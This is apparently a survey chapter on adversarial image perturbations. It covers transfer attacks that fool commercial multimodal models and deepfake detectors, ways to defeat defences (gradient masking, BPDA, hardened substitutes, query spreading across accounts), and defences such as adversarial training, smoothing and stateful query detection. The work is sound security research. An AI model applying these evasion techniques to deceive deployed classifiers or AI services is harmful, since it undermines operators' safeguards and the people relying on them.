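In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published IAU-FOA, a successor to FOA-Attack. It computes the noise on many versions of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, and matches small regions of the two pictures as well as their overall content. The researchers used five substitutes: three versions of CLIP, the small open multimodal model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone. The budget was again 16/255, with 1,000 pairs per target and GPT-4o as judge. They had also tested five newer models in August, and three of these appear in the last rows of the table.

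| Target model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

On the other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, IAU-FOA reached 55.7% and 59.6%.

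The two groups' measurements agree well where they overlap. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 38.3% of pairs against GPT-5.4 in the study by Jia and colleagues, who gave it two more substitutes, and on 37.9% in the study by Yuan and colleagues. The extra substitutes evidently improved that attack little, so IAU-FOA's lead probably comes mostly from its method.

Jia and colleagues chose some of IAU-FOA's settings by testing them on the six commercial models in their main test, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. The August test is a fairer check because they did not use its five models to choose the settings. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on these models, compared with 75.0% on the first six. The averages of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack fell further, by 12 and 14 points, so the newer models were probably harder to fool, and the choice of settings probably made little difference.

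*One Attack to Fool Them All*, from September 2026, reports the highest average success rate for targeted attacks among these studies. Its method succeeded on 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, and on 77.2% against GPT-5.4. It uses the same three versions of CLIP as FRA-Attack, but it also makes the altered picture match text descriptions of the intended image and uses several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. M-Attack reached 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in this study and 23.4% in the one by Yuan and colleagues, so the test may have been slightly easier here, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

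The noise limit can affect success rates more than the choice of method. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 1% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Yuan and colleagues limited its noise to 16/255. It succeeded on 27.7% when Jia and colleagues used its original settings, which do not keep to that limit.

A closed service may also compress or filter uploaded pictures before its encoder receives them. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of such processing on 100 pairs. Averaged over six models, IAU-FOA succeeded on 85.5% of the pairs without processing, 80.3% after JPEG compression at 75% quality and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. All three attacks scored about ten points higher on these pairs than on the full set. Yuan and colleagues found that JPEG compression hardly affected FRA-Attack, but a slight blur cut its success to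 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4.

The five models from August appear to be the newest with published results. Papers up to October 2026 seem to contain no transfer tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), which covers another transfer attack, shows examples from GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Older results are a poor guide to the untested models because the trend differs between companies. IAU-FOA did worse on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, but better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

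### Sixty deepfake detectors

None of these tests can show how much the attacker's success depended on how closely the substitutes resembled the hidden model. Mamede and colleagues studied that question by training every model themselves. They built 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three vision transformers), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Each detector first learned either to classify ImageNet photographs or to recognise faces, and then learned to spot swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four.

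The researchers took 2,000 manipulated test images and computed noise for each one on every detector, with a budget of 8/255. They used both a version of AutoAttack without the loss that requires at least three classes and a Carlini–Wagner attack that averages over slight rotations, shifts, changes of size and random noise. They then tested each of the resulting 240,000 images on every detector except the one used to compute its noise, giving 3,540 combinations of substitute and target for each attack.

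AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack each fooled the detector whose gradients they used more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.21% of images and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 19.52%, so an attacker who picked one substitute at random would usually fail.

Two detectors with the same architecture may also share training data, so simply averaging the results for similar and dissimilar pairs could mislead. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared matched pairs. To isolate the effect of architecture, for example, they took substitutes pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, and targets pretrained on faces and trained on edited ones. Within this group, they subtracted the average attack success rate for pairs with different architectures from the average for pairs with the same architecture. They repeated this for every other combination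 of pretraining and training data, then averaged the differences. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added.

| Property shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Both convolutional or both transformers, but not the same architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

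All eight effects were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training images mattered most for the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the best substitute for a given target depends on the attack. One possible reason is that averaging over small transformations removes details that depend on the architecture and leaves more of what the detectors learned from the data. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal representations, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

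The importance of pretraining helps attackers because many developers start from the same few public models. Even when a developer keeps a detector's final weights and training images secret, the detector can still be vulnerable if outsiders can guess how it was pretrained.

### The average and the best of many

The averages include many poorly matched substitutes, so they can make a target look safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted an image as a success if noise from at least one substitute made the target misclassify it. By this measure, the success rate rose to 96.37% with all 59 other detectors as substitutes and both attacks available.

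For a stricter test, they then excluded every substitute that had the target's architecture or had learned from all of the target's manipulated training images. Depending on the target, this left 30 or 40 substitutes, and so 60 or 80 altered versions of each picture. At least one version worked for 64.48% of images, compared with 29.71% for AutoAttack alone and 62.59% for the Carlini–Wagner attack alone. The remaining substitutes could still share the target's kind of pretraining and some of its training images.

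An attacker with the same substitutes and altered images could achieve at most this 64.48% by sending one version of each picture. To reach it, the attacker would have to know in advance which version fools the target, and the best choice can change from picture to picture. Mamede and colleagues could choose correctly because they had the target's answers to every version.

Taking the best of many attempts raises the success rate even if no substitute is particularly good. Suppose each of 30 altered versions has a 5% chance of fooling the target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

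1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

but an attacker who has to send a single version still succeeds only 5% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, because an image that fools the target with one substitute's noise is more likely to do so with another's.

An attacker who cannot query the target could still do better than the average by guessing its kind of pretraining. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, success averaged 27% when the substitute and target were both pretrained on ImageNet and 33% when both were pretrained on face recognition, compared with 6% and 12% when their pretraining differed. Computing one perturbation on several substitutes at once might help further, but the study used only one substitute at a time. An attacker who can query the target could achieve the 64.48% rate by submitting the 60 or 80 versions in turn until one works.

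The bound applies only to these attacks and substitutes, and a better method could exceed it. The detectors were also far from perfect. Their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random manipulated image higher than a random authentic one, averaged 93.1% on the type of manipulation each had trained on, but 75.3% on a mixture of all types and 62.6% when the authentic images came from another collection. Guessing would give 50%. A weak detector may classify many manipulated images correctly by only a small margin, so even poorly matched noise could change the classification. Mamede and colleagues trained each of the 60 detectors only once, and none was hardened against attack.

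## Training the target model to resist

A developer can make a model harder to fool by training it differently or by cleaning each image before the model classifies it. It is hard to tell whether such a defence works, because some defences only stop an attacker from computing the noise on the target, and the attacker can compute it on a substitute model instead.

### Gradient masking

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find adversarial noise. But 119 rounds to 112 and 121 rounds to 128, so rounding can turn a change of 2 colour steps into a change of 16. Noise that fools the model still exists, and the attacker may need less of it than without rounding.

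This is gradient masking, the same effect that made defensive distillation look secure until the Carlini–Wagner attack. Papernot and colleagues had already bypassed distillation in 2016 without the target's weights. They tested digit classifiers trained with three strengths of distillation. The fast gradient sign method worked poorly when they computed the noise on the distilled network itself, but noise from a substitute succeeded at all three distillation strengths. They suggested that distillation had flattened the gradients near the training images, while the substitute, which had learned only from the target's labels, still had usable gradients.

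Anyone who has the target's weights (white-box access) can also train a substitute, so white-box access should never be a disadvantage. If noise computed on a substitute fools the target more often than noise computed on the target itself, the white-box attack has failed to find noise that works, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. Papernot and colleagues compared the two for digit classifiers that they had trained on altered images. The last two columns show how often the fast gradient sign method succeeded.

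| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Noise computed on the target | Noise computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

The classifier trained with the smaller budget had mostly learned to mask its gradients. The one trained with the larger budget was much harder to fool with either attack, at least when the noise was no stronger than in training. A defence can also pass this comparison because the substitute was poor, so passing is weaker evidence than failing.

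Many early defences hid gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) cites a 2018 re-evaluation by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which found that such defences give a false sense of security because an attacker can adapt to get past them. In one such adaptation, called BPDA, the attacker runs the image through the defence as usual but computes the gradient as if the step that hides it had returned its input unchanged. With the rounding defence, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original pixels. The approximation is good as long as the defence changes the image only slightly.

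### Reinforcement learning as a defence

A defence published in June 2026 shows why the comparison is still needed. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each training image, the network picks a class, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time completely at random. If the choice is correct, training makes it more likely. The random choices make the weight updates much noisier than in ordinary training.

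The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last column adds adversarial training to the same method.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.7% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| PGD noise computed on the model itself | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| PGD noise from the ordinary model | – | 8.3% | 30.9% |
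| PGD noise from an adversarially trained ordinary model | 7.2% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |

The 55.8% accuracy overstates the reinforcement-learning model's resistance to noise. Such accuracy would be very surprising because the PGD noise had a Euclidean length of up to 7.0, equivalent to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 32/255, whereas RobustBench limits this distance to 0.5. Noise from the ordinary model reduced the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy to 8.3%, so effective noise existed for more than nine images in ten, and PGD had failed to find most of it. The noise that PGD computed on the reinforcement-learning model was also weak against other models, leaving the ordinary one 48.5% accurate.

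Zou and colleagues also examined why PGD failed. On the ordinary model, the gradients at consecutive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the other model it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Auto-PGD, the version in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size, reduced the two models' accuracies to 15.4% and 16.7%, nearly erasing the difference between them. The Square Attack figures may include images on which AutoAttack's other attacks had already succeeded, since the accuracies never rise from one attack to the next, but the two models still end up about equally weak.

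The researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning leaves the adversarial regions in place, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The model trained with both did better than the others against transferred noise and Square Attack, so some of its resistance is real. But its accuracy was 48.6% under white-box PGD and only 22.6% under noise from another model, so the PGD test alone overstated its robustness by at least 26 points. The method is also slow, taking about 300 minutes instead of 20 minutes to train the small network on one processor.

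### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes what the developer asks of the model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss under the worst noise that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the noise, and the average runs over all training images x with their correct classes y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from earlier sections, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Mądry and colleagues put the method in this form in 2017. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the developer approximates it with PGD. One training step might go as follows:

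1. The developer takes a batch of 256 labelled images, keeps the weights fixed and runs seven steps of PGD on each image.
2. The network classifies the altered images, and the developer computes the loss against their correct labels.
3. The developer computes the gradient g of this loss with respect to the weights and updates them to θ − η·g, where η is a small step size.
4. The developer discards the noise and takes the next batch.

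The fourth step matters because the noise that worked best against the old weights may fail against the new ones, while other noise now works. Papernot and colleagues could not compute fresh noise at every training step on Google's service, so they added large sets of altered digits only occasionally. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits and 100% of newly altered ones.

A linear classifier shows what a model learns from adversarial training. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the classifier is right when the score y·(w·x) is positive, and the worst noise lowers the score by ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Suppose that one value in the image, multiplied by y, averages 0.02. A weight of 1 on that value adds 0.02 to the score on average, but noise with a budget of ε = 8/255 can subtract 0.031, so training tends to push the weight towards zero. A value that averages 0.3 is still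 worth using. Adversarial training therefore discards weak evidence, similar to the fragile features that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues described. Because that evidence helps on unaltered images, accuracy on them usually falls.

The seven PGD steps make each update take about eight times as much computation. Free adversarial training reduces this by using one backward pass through the network to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. The developer updates the noise and the weights together and repeats this several times on the same batch. Awad and colleagues trained 36 ImageNet architectures in this way, with four repeats and a budget of 2/255. The resistance falls quickly when the noise exceeds the training budget. One of their networks, DenseNet121, correctly classified 63.5% of unaltered images, 33.3% under PGD at 2/255 and 8.1% at 5/255.

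### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. For each set of images, the table gives the entry with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Images | Budget | Top entry, unaltered images | Top entry, AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
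| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Robust accuracy has improved considerably since Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, which scored 44.0% when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it in 2020. But an attacker with the weights can still fool the top CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on about a fifth of the images they normally classify correctly. The ImageNet result also assumes a perturbation limit of 4/255, which is half the CIFAR-10 limit and a quarter of the 16/255 common in transfer tests.

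The top entries are 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from differences in model design rather than from adversarial training. The 30 hardened ImageNet models averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary classifier but only 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same architecture.

The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and better ones may exist outside the RobustBench leaderboard. Researchers still rely on the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) took 17 of its hardened ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and tested them at the same perturbation limit of 4/255. Developers could also end up tuning their defences to AutoAttack, so RobustBench accepts results from attacks designed for a particular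 model as well.

### Training on noise from other models

A model that trains only on noise computed from its own gradients can lower its training loss by masking those gradients, which weakens the noise without making the model more resistant. In 2017, a group including Florian Tramèr and Ian Goodfellow proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds noise computed on other models whose weights stay fixed. The model being trained cannot weaken that noise by changing its own gradients. A transfer attacker would also use noise computed on other models. But the training covers only the models and attacks the developer included, and an attacker may use different ones.

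Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested how far this protection extends. They trained five detectors of different designs on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated faces. For the hardened versions, they added noise of up to 9/255 to a fifth of the training images. They generated the noise with the fast gradient sign method, PGD or FPBA, an attack that also targets frequency patterns in deepfakes. They computed it on an ordinary detector with the same architecture as the one being trained, or on detectors with several architectures.

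They then attacked the detectors on new images from FaceForensics++ and on images from another collection, Celeb-DF. The table shows the average success rate of the three attacks, with substitutes of the same or a different architecture.

| Noise used in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, different architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, different architecture |
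|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, training on noise from several architectures protected detectors much better against substitutes with a different design. The variety of attacks also mattered. Detectors trained only on PGD noise from their own architecture almost always resisted such noise, but the fast gradient sign method still fooled them on 31% of images and FPBA on 30%.

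On Celeb-DF, most of the benefit disappeared, and some kinds of training made the detectors easier to fool. Serrano and colleagues report that training on PGD noise from several architectures reduced the success of attacks from a different architecture by 18.9%. That figure appears to come from comparing an average over all three attacks with the original success rate of PGD alone, which was 66.7%. Compared with the original average for all three attacks, 55.8%, the reduction is only 3%.

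These rates include the detectors' ordinary mistakes, which were common on Celeb-DF. The unhardened detectors had an AUC of 95.4% on FaceForensics++ and 79.8% on Celeb-DF, compared with 50% for guessing. Hardening hardly changed the AUC on FaceForensics++ and slightly raised it on Celeb-DF, so it did not cause the usual loss of accuracy.

The experiment also left out two kinds of attacker. The first is one with different training data. The substitutes and targets were all trained on FaceForensics++, so the Celeb-DF results only cover unfamiliar pictures. The second is one who computes the noise on a hardened detector, and who would probably do better. The researchers computed all the test noise on ordinary detectors, so the 1.1% in the table is not a white-box result.

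### Purification and randomised smoothing

A developer can also leave the classifier f unchanged and put a purifier g in front of it, so that the system classifies an image x as f(g(x)). Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. Diffusion purifiers first add random noise to drown out the adversarial noise, then use a generative model to remove both step by step.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, with a noise budget of 4/255. PGD noise computed on the classifier alone fooled it on every image without a purifier, but on an average of only 16% of images with one. For four of the five diffusion purifiers, the rate was about 5% or 6%. These low rates do not establish robustness, because the attack did not take the purifier into account.

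Wang, Zheng and colleagues then computed the noise through a substitute purifier, a diffusion model with only three denoising steps. Because the substitute's output is partly random, they averaged the gradient over five runs at each step of PGD. The resulting noise fooled the classifier on 79.5% of images on average, with a range of 58% to 96% depending on the purifier. Against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, success rose from 6.0% to 63.6%. BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, reached only 15.8% against DiffPure because diffusion changes images too much for that approximation to work.

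The choice of substitute mattered here too, as noise computed through a simple averaging filter succeeded on only 7.4% of images against DiffPure. The attacker never used the target purifier but had the exact weights of the classifier behind it, so the test does not show how well the attack would work if both were private.

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, offers something that neither purification nor adversarial training can, which is a guarantee. The added noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving the image a short distance changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote by much. If a share p of the copies receives the winning class, then after any change of Euclidean length r the share is still at least

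Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The class keeps its majority as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), and this distance is the certificate. If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies agree, it is 0.32.

The certificate holds against every attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who has the weights. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be incorrect. The developer can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

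The guaranteed distance is short. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a length of 0.32 amounts to changing every value by about a fifth of one colour step. Noise with a budget of 16/255 can have a length of 24. The attacks that fooled a smoothed model in the February 2026 transfer benchmark could therefore use noise far longer than any such certificate covers.

### Hardened models as substitutes

Jiang and Chen found that a hardened network can be a better substitute than an ordinary one, so hardening one model can make others easier to attack. Awad and colleagues computed noise on four small architectures and tested it on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a hardened version of each. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs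 with a budget of 16/255, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Substitute | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Hardening protected the targets against attacks made with ordinary substitutes. But attackers can also use a hardened substitute, and against those attacks the hardened targets did worse than the ordinary ones. This is partly because they were less accurate to begin with. The hardened versions of DenseNet201 and EfficientNet-B7, two of the targets, correctly classified only 64.9% and 68.6% of unaltered images. The attacks' noise limit was also eight times the 2/255 used in training, far beyond what the hardened targets would be expected to resist.

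Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened networks rely on features that many models share. In one example, a hardened network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Their evidence for this is a few example pictures. Demontis and colleagues had measured an advantage for smoother substitutes on much smaller models, and that advantage could also explain the result.

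The shared weakness is smaller but still visible when there is less noise and the targets are better defended. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested four hardened ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with a noise budget of 4/255, using only images that every model had classified correctly without the noise. PGD noise from one hardened classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images on average. OPS, the strongest transfer attack in their tests on ordinary models, succeeded about as often, at 5.9%.

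The results for the hardened ResNet-50 show that similar training can matter more than similar architecture. PGD noise from an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly ever fooled it, but noise from hardened models with three other designs fooled it on about 7% of images. Noise computed from its own weights fooled it on 32.2%. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected each model's loss, and in which direction. These maps had almost nothing in common for ordinary models but overlapped for hardened ones.

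The overlap can be much greater between vision encoders. The researchers gave the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5 different hardened versions of CLIP, keeping the rest of the model the same, and attacked its answers to questions about pictures. When the model used SimCLIP, one of the hardened versions, noise computed with the ordinary CLIP encoder never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Noise computed with FARE, another hardened version, did so for 11.6% of pictures, and noise computed with SimCLIP itself did so for 12.8%. An attacker who already had FARE's weights would have gained very little from having SimCLIP's.

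## Restricting queries and keeping the model secret

An operator who keeps the weights private can also limit what outsiders learn from queries by capping the number of images a customer may submit, returning only part of each answer, or recording past images. These controls don't require retraining the model, but each slows only some attacks, and most make the service worse for honest customers.

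### Rate limits and prices

A cap on queries slows query attacks and model extraction, but it does nothing against an attacker who computes the noise offline. To stop a query attack, the cap must be lower than the number of queries the attack needs, which is now very small for untargeted attacks. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) allowed the Square Attack 1,000 queries per image and a noise budget of 0.05. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.5% of ImageNet photographs, averaging 134 queries per success.

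Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018. At that price, an attack that takes 134 queries costs 32 cents. To raise that to $100, the operator would have to charge about 75 cents per image, and an honest customer with 10,000 photographs to sort would pay $7,500 instead of $24.

Query limits work better against attacks that need many queries. With 100 queries a day, a targeted label-only attack that needs 10,000 takes more than three months, and collecting 60,000 answers to train a substitute takes about 20 months. But an attacker with ten accounts needs only a tenth of that time. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) therefore judges a defence by how many accounts the attacker has to open. It assumes that each account requires something such as a valid phone number or credit card, which honest customers also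 have to provide.

### Labels instead of scores

If a system returns only the top class, attackers have to use label-only methods. This still slows targeted attacks considerably, but the best untargeted attacks need only a few dozen queries on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Withholding the scores also hurts customers who use them. A clinic that sends uncertain scans to a doctor, for example, can't tell from the label alone which scans to send.

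Rounding the scores is a compromise that leaves customers an approximate value, but an attacker can ignore the scores and use the labels. Neither rounding the scores nor withholding them prevents model extraction. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) points out that an attacker can still train a copy on the top class alone, as Orekondy and colleagues did, though the copy was less accurate.

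### Distorting the scores

An operator can also return misleading scores while leaving the top class unchanged. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence of this kind, known as AAA. Let M be the margin, the raw score of the top class minus that of the runner-up. The Square Attack keeps any change to the image that lowers M. The simplest version of AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and adjusts the scores so that the attacker sees

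M′ = 2τ·⌊M/τ⌋ + τ − M

where ⌊M/τ⌋ is M/τ rounded down. If τ is 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. Noise that brings the image closer to a wrong class seems to make things worse, so the attacker discards it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, AAA kept a network 80.59% accurate, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence.

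An attacker who suspects the trick can look for higher margins instead. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly. The experiments used the Square Attack with ε = 0.05, up to 2,500 queries and different rules for when to keep a change. The table shows the accuracy after the attacks.

| Which changes the attacker keeps | No defence | AAA, simple version | AAA, wavy version | Dashed Line Defense |
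|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that lower the margin | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| The same, but reversing direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Some that raise the margin, fewer as time passes | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Reversing direction removed most of the simple version's protection and much of the wavy version's, even though the wavy version was designed to resist such attackers. Fu and colleagues' own method switches between two formulas within each interval, so attackers can't rely on either direction. Its lowest accuracy under attack was 60.9%, but that attack is weak, since it left even the undefended network 58.1% accurate. A better attack that tolerates misleading scores might lower the method's accuracy much further.

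The distortion can be severe for honest customers. With Fu and colleagues' default settings, a true margin of 5.8 appears as 5.86, but a true margin of 5.9 appears as 0.03. The model's true odds for its top class over the runner-up are more than 300 to 1 in both cases, but a customer shown the second margin sees almost even odds.

Javeri and colleagues use the model's own gradients to choose the false scores, so that the slope an attacker measures points away from the true one. This lowered the Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer. On ImageNet, the defence moved an average of 29% of the probability from some classes to others, and each answer took about 15% longer to compute. The researchers tested the vision transformer against two attacks adapted to such defences. These succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images,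 less often than the unmodified Square Attack, so they were not a demanding test of the defence.

All these methods preserve the top class, so they cannot hinder a label-only attack, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The best untargeted label-only attacks need so few queries that an attacker who receives distorted scores is probably better off using only the labels.

### Detecting model extraction

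Someone copying a model may never submit two similar pictures, and each picture can look harmless, so a detector has to examine many queries together. PRADA, an early example, checks whether the distances between one customer's queries follow the usual pattern. An attacker can evade PRADA by spreading the queries over several accounts.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examine all traffic together, regardless of account. They built their detector for language models, so its results may not carry over to images. It converts each query into a list of numbers and compares a window of 1,500 recent queries, X, with past harmless ones, Y:

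D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here k measures how similar two queries are. If both sets contain the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing sets of harmless traffic with each other, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of harmless windows and caught every window that contained only attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows when a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when a twentieth did. An alarm applies to the whole window, so the operator still has to find out which customer caused it.

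An image version would probably catch the random photographs that Orekondy and colleagues sent to a bird classifier, because users of such a service seldom submit pictures of other things. It would have much more difficulty telling random photographs from ordinary queries at a service that accepts photographs of anything. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also lists watermarking among the defences. A watermark can help an owner prove that a model is a stolen copy, but it does not stop the thief from using the copy to compute adversarial noise.

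### Recognising runs of similar images

Query attacks are easier to detect than extraction because they submit many slightly different versions of one picture. Stateful detection looks for these similar images by recording past queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced the idea in 2019 with a detector that monitored each account separately and banned any that submitted too many similar images. In one later test, an attacker who opened a new account after each ban still got answers to 322 of 328 queries.

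Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, developed to close this loophole, compares each image with those from all accounts:

1. The detector rounds every pixel value in steps of 50, which removes most small changes.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every stretch of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping stretches.
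3. It converts each stretch into a hash, a scrambled number that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. A secret random value, the salt, goes into the calculation so that outsiders can't predict the result.
4. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint and compares them with all stored fingerprints. If more than 25 match any earlier one, it rejects the query.

If two images differ by one colour step in every value, only about 2% of the values still differ after rounding. A stretch of 20 values then stays the same with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so most of the fingerprint matches. Unrelated photographs share almost no stretches.

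In the 2020 tests, Blacklight detected all five attacks, most of them within seven queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. The final version of the paper (2022) extended the tests to eight attacks, with similar results. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers have since defeated Blacklight and other early stateful detectors.

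Ordinary test images are also an easy test for false alarms, because honest customers sometimes submit near-duplicates. A fixed security camera, for example, may send thousands of almost identical pictures a day. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) separate such pictures from attacks by also tracking how the model's scores change over time. Their detector first groups similar images using randomised fingerprints. When a group reaches 15 images, the detector tracks the probability that the model gives, across the group, to the class it predicted for the first image. These scores should vary without any pattern for a camera, but they drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

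The detector measures this drift with the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations between each score and later ones:

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of images and rₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are unrelated. If the test uses only neighbouring scores and their correlation is 0.6, then Q is 6.6 for 15 images. A value that high would occur by chance about 1% of the time, which is below the detector's limit of 2.5%, so the detector raises an alarm. With five images, the same correlation would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the limit, so the method needs a fairly long run of images.

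Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among 7,000 harmless pictures, 2,000 of them camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
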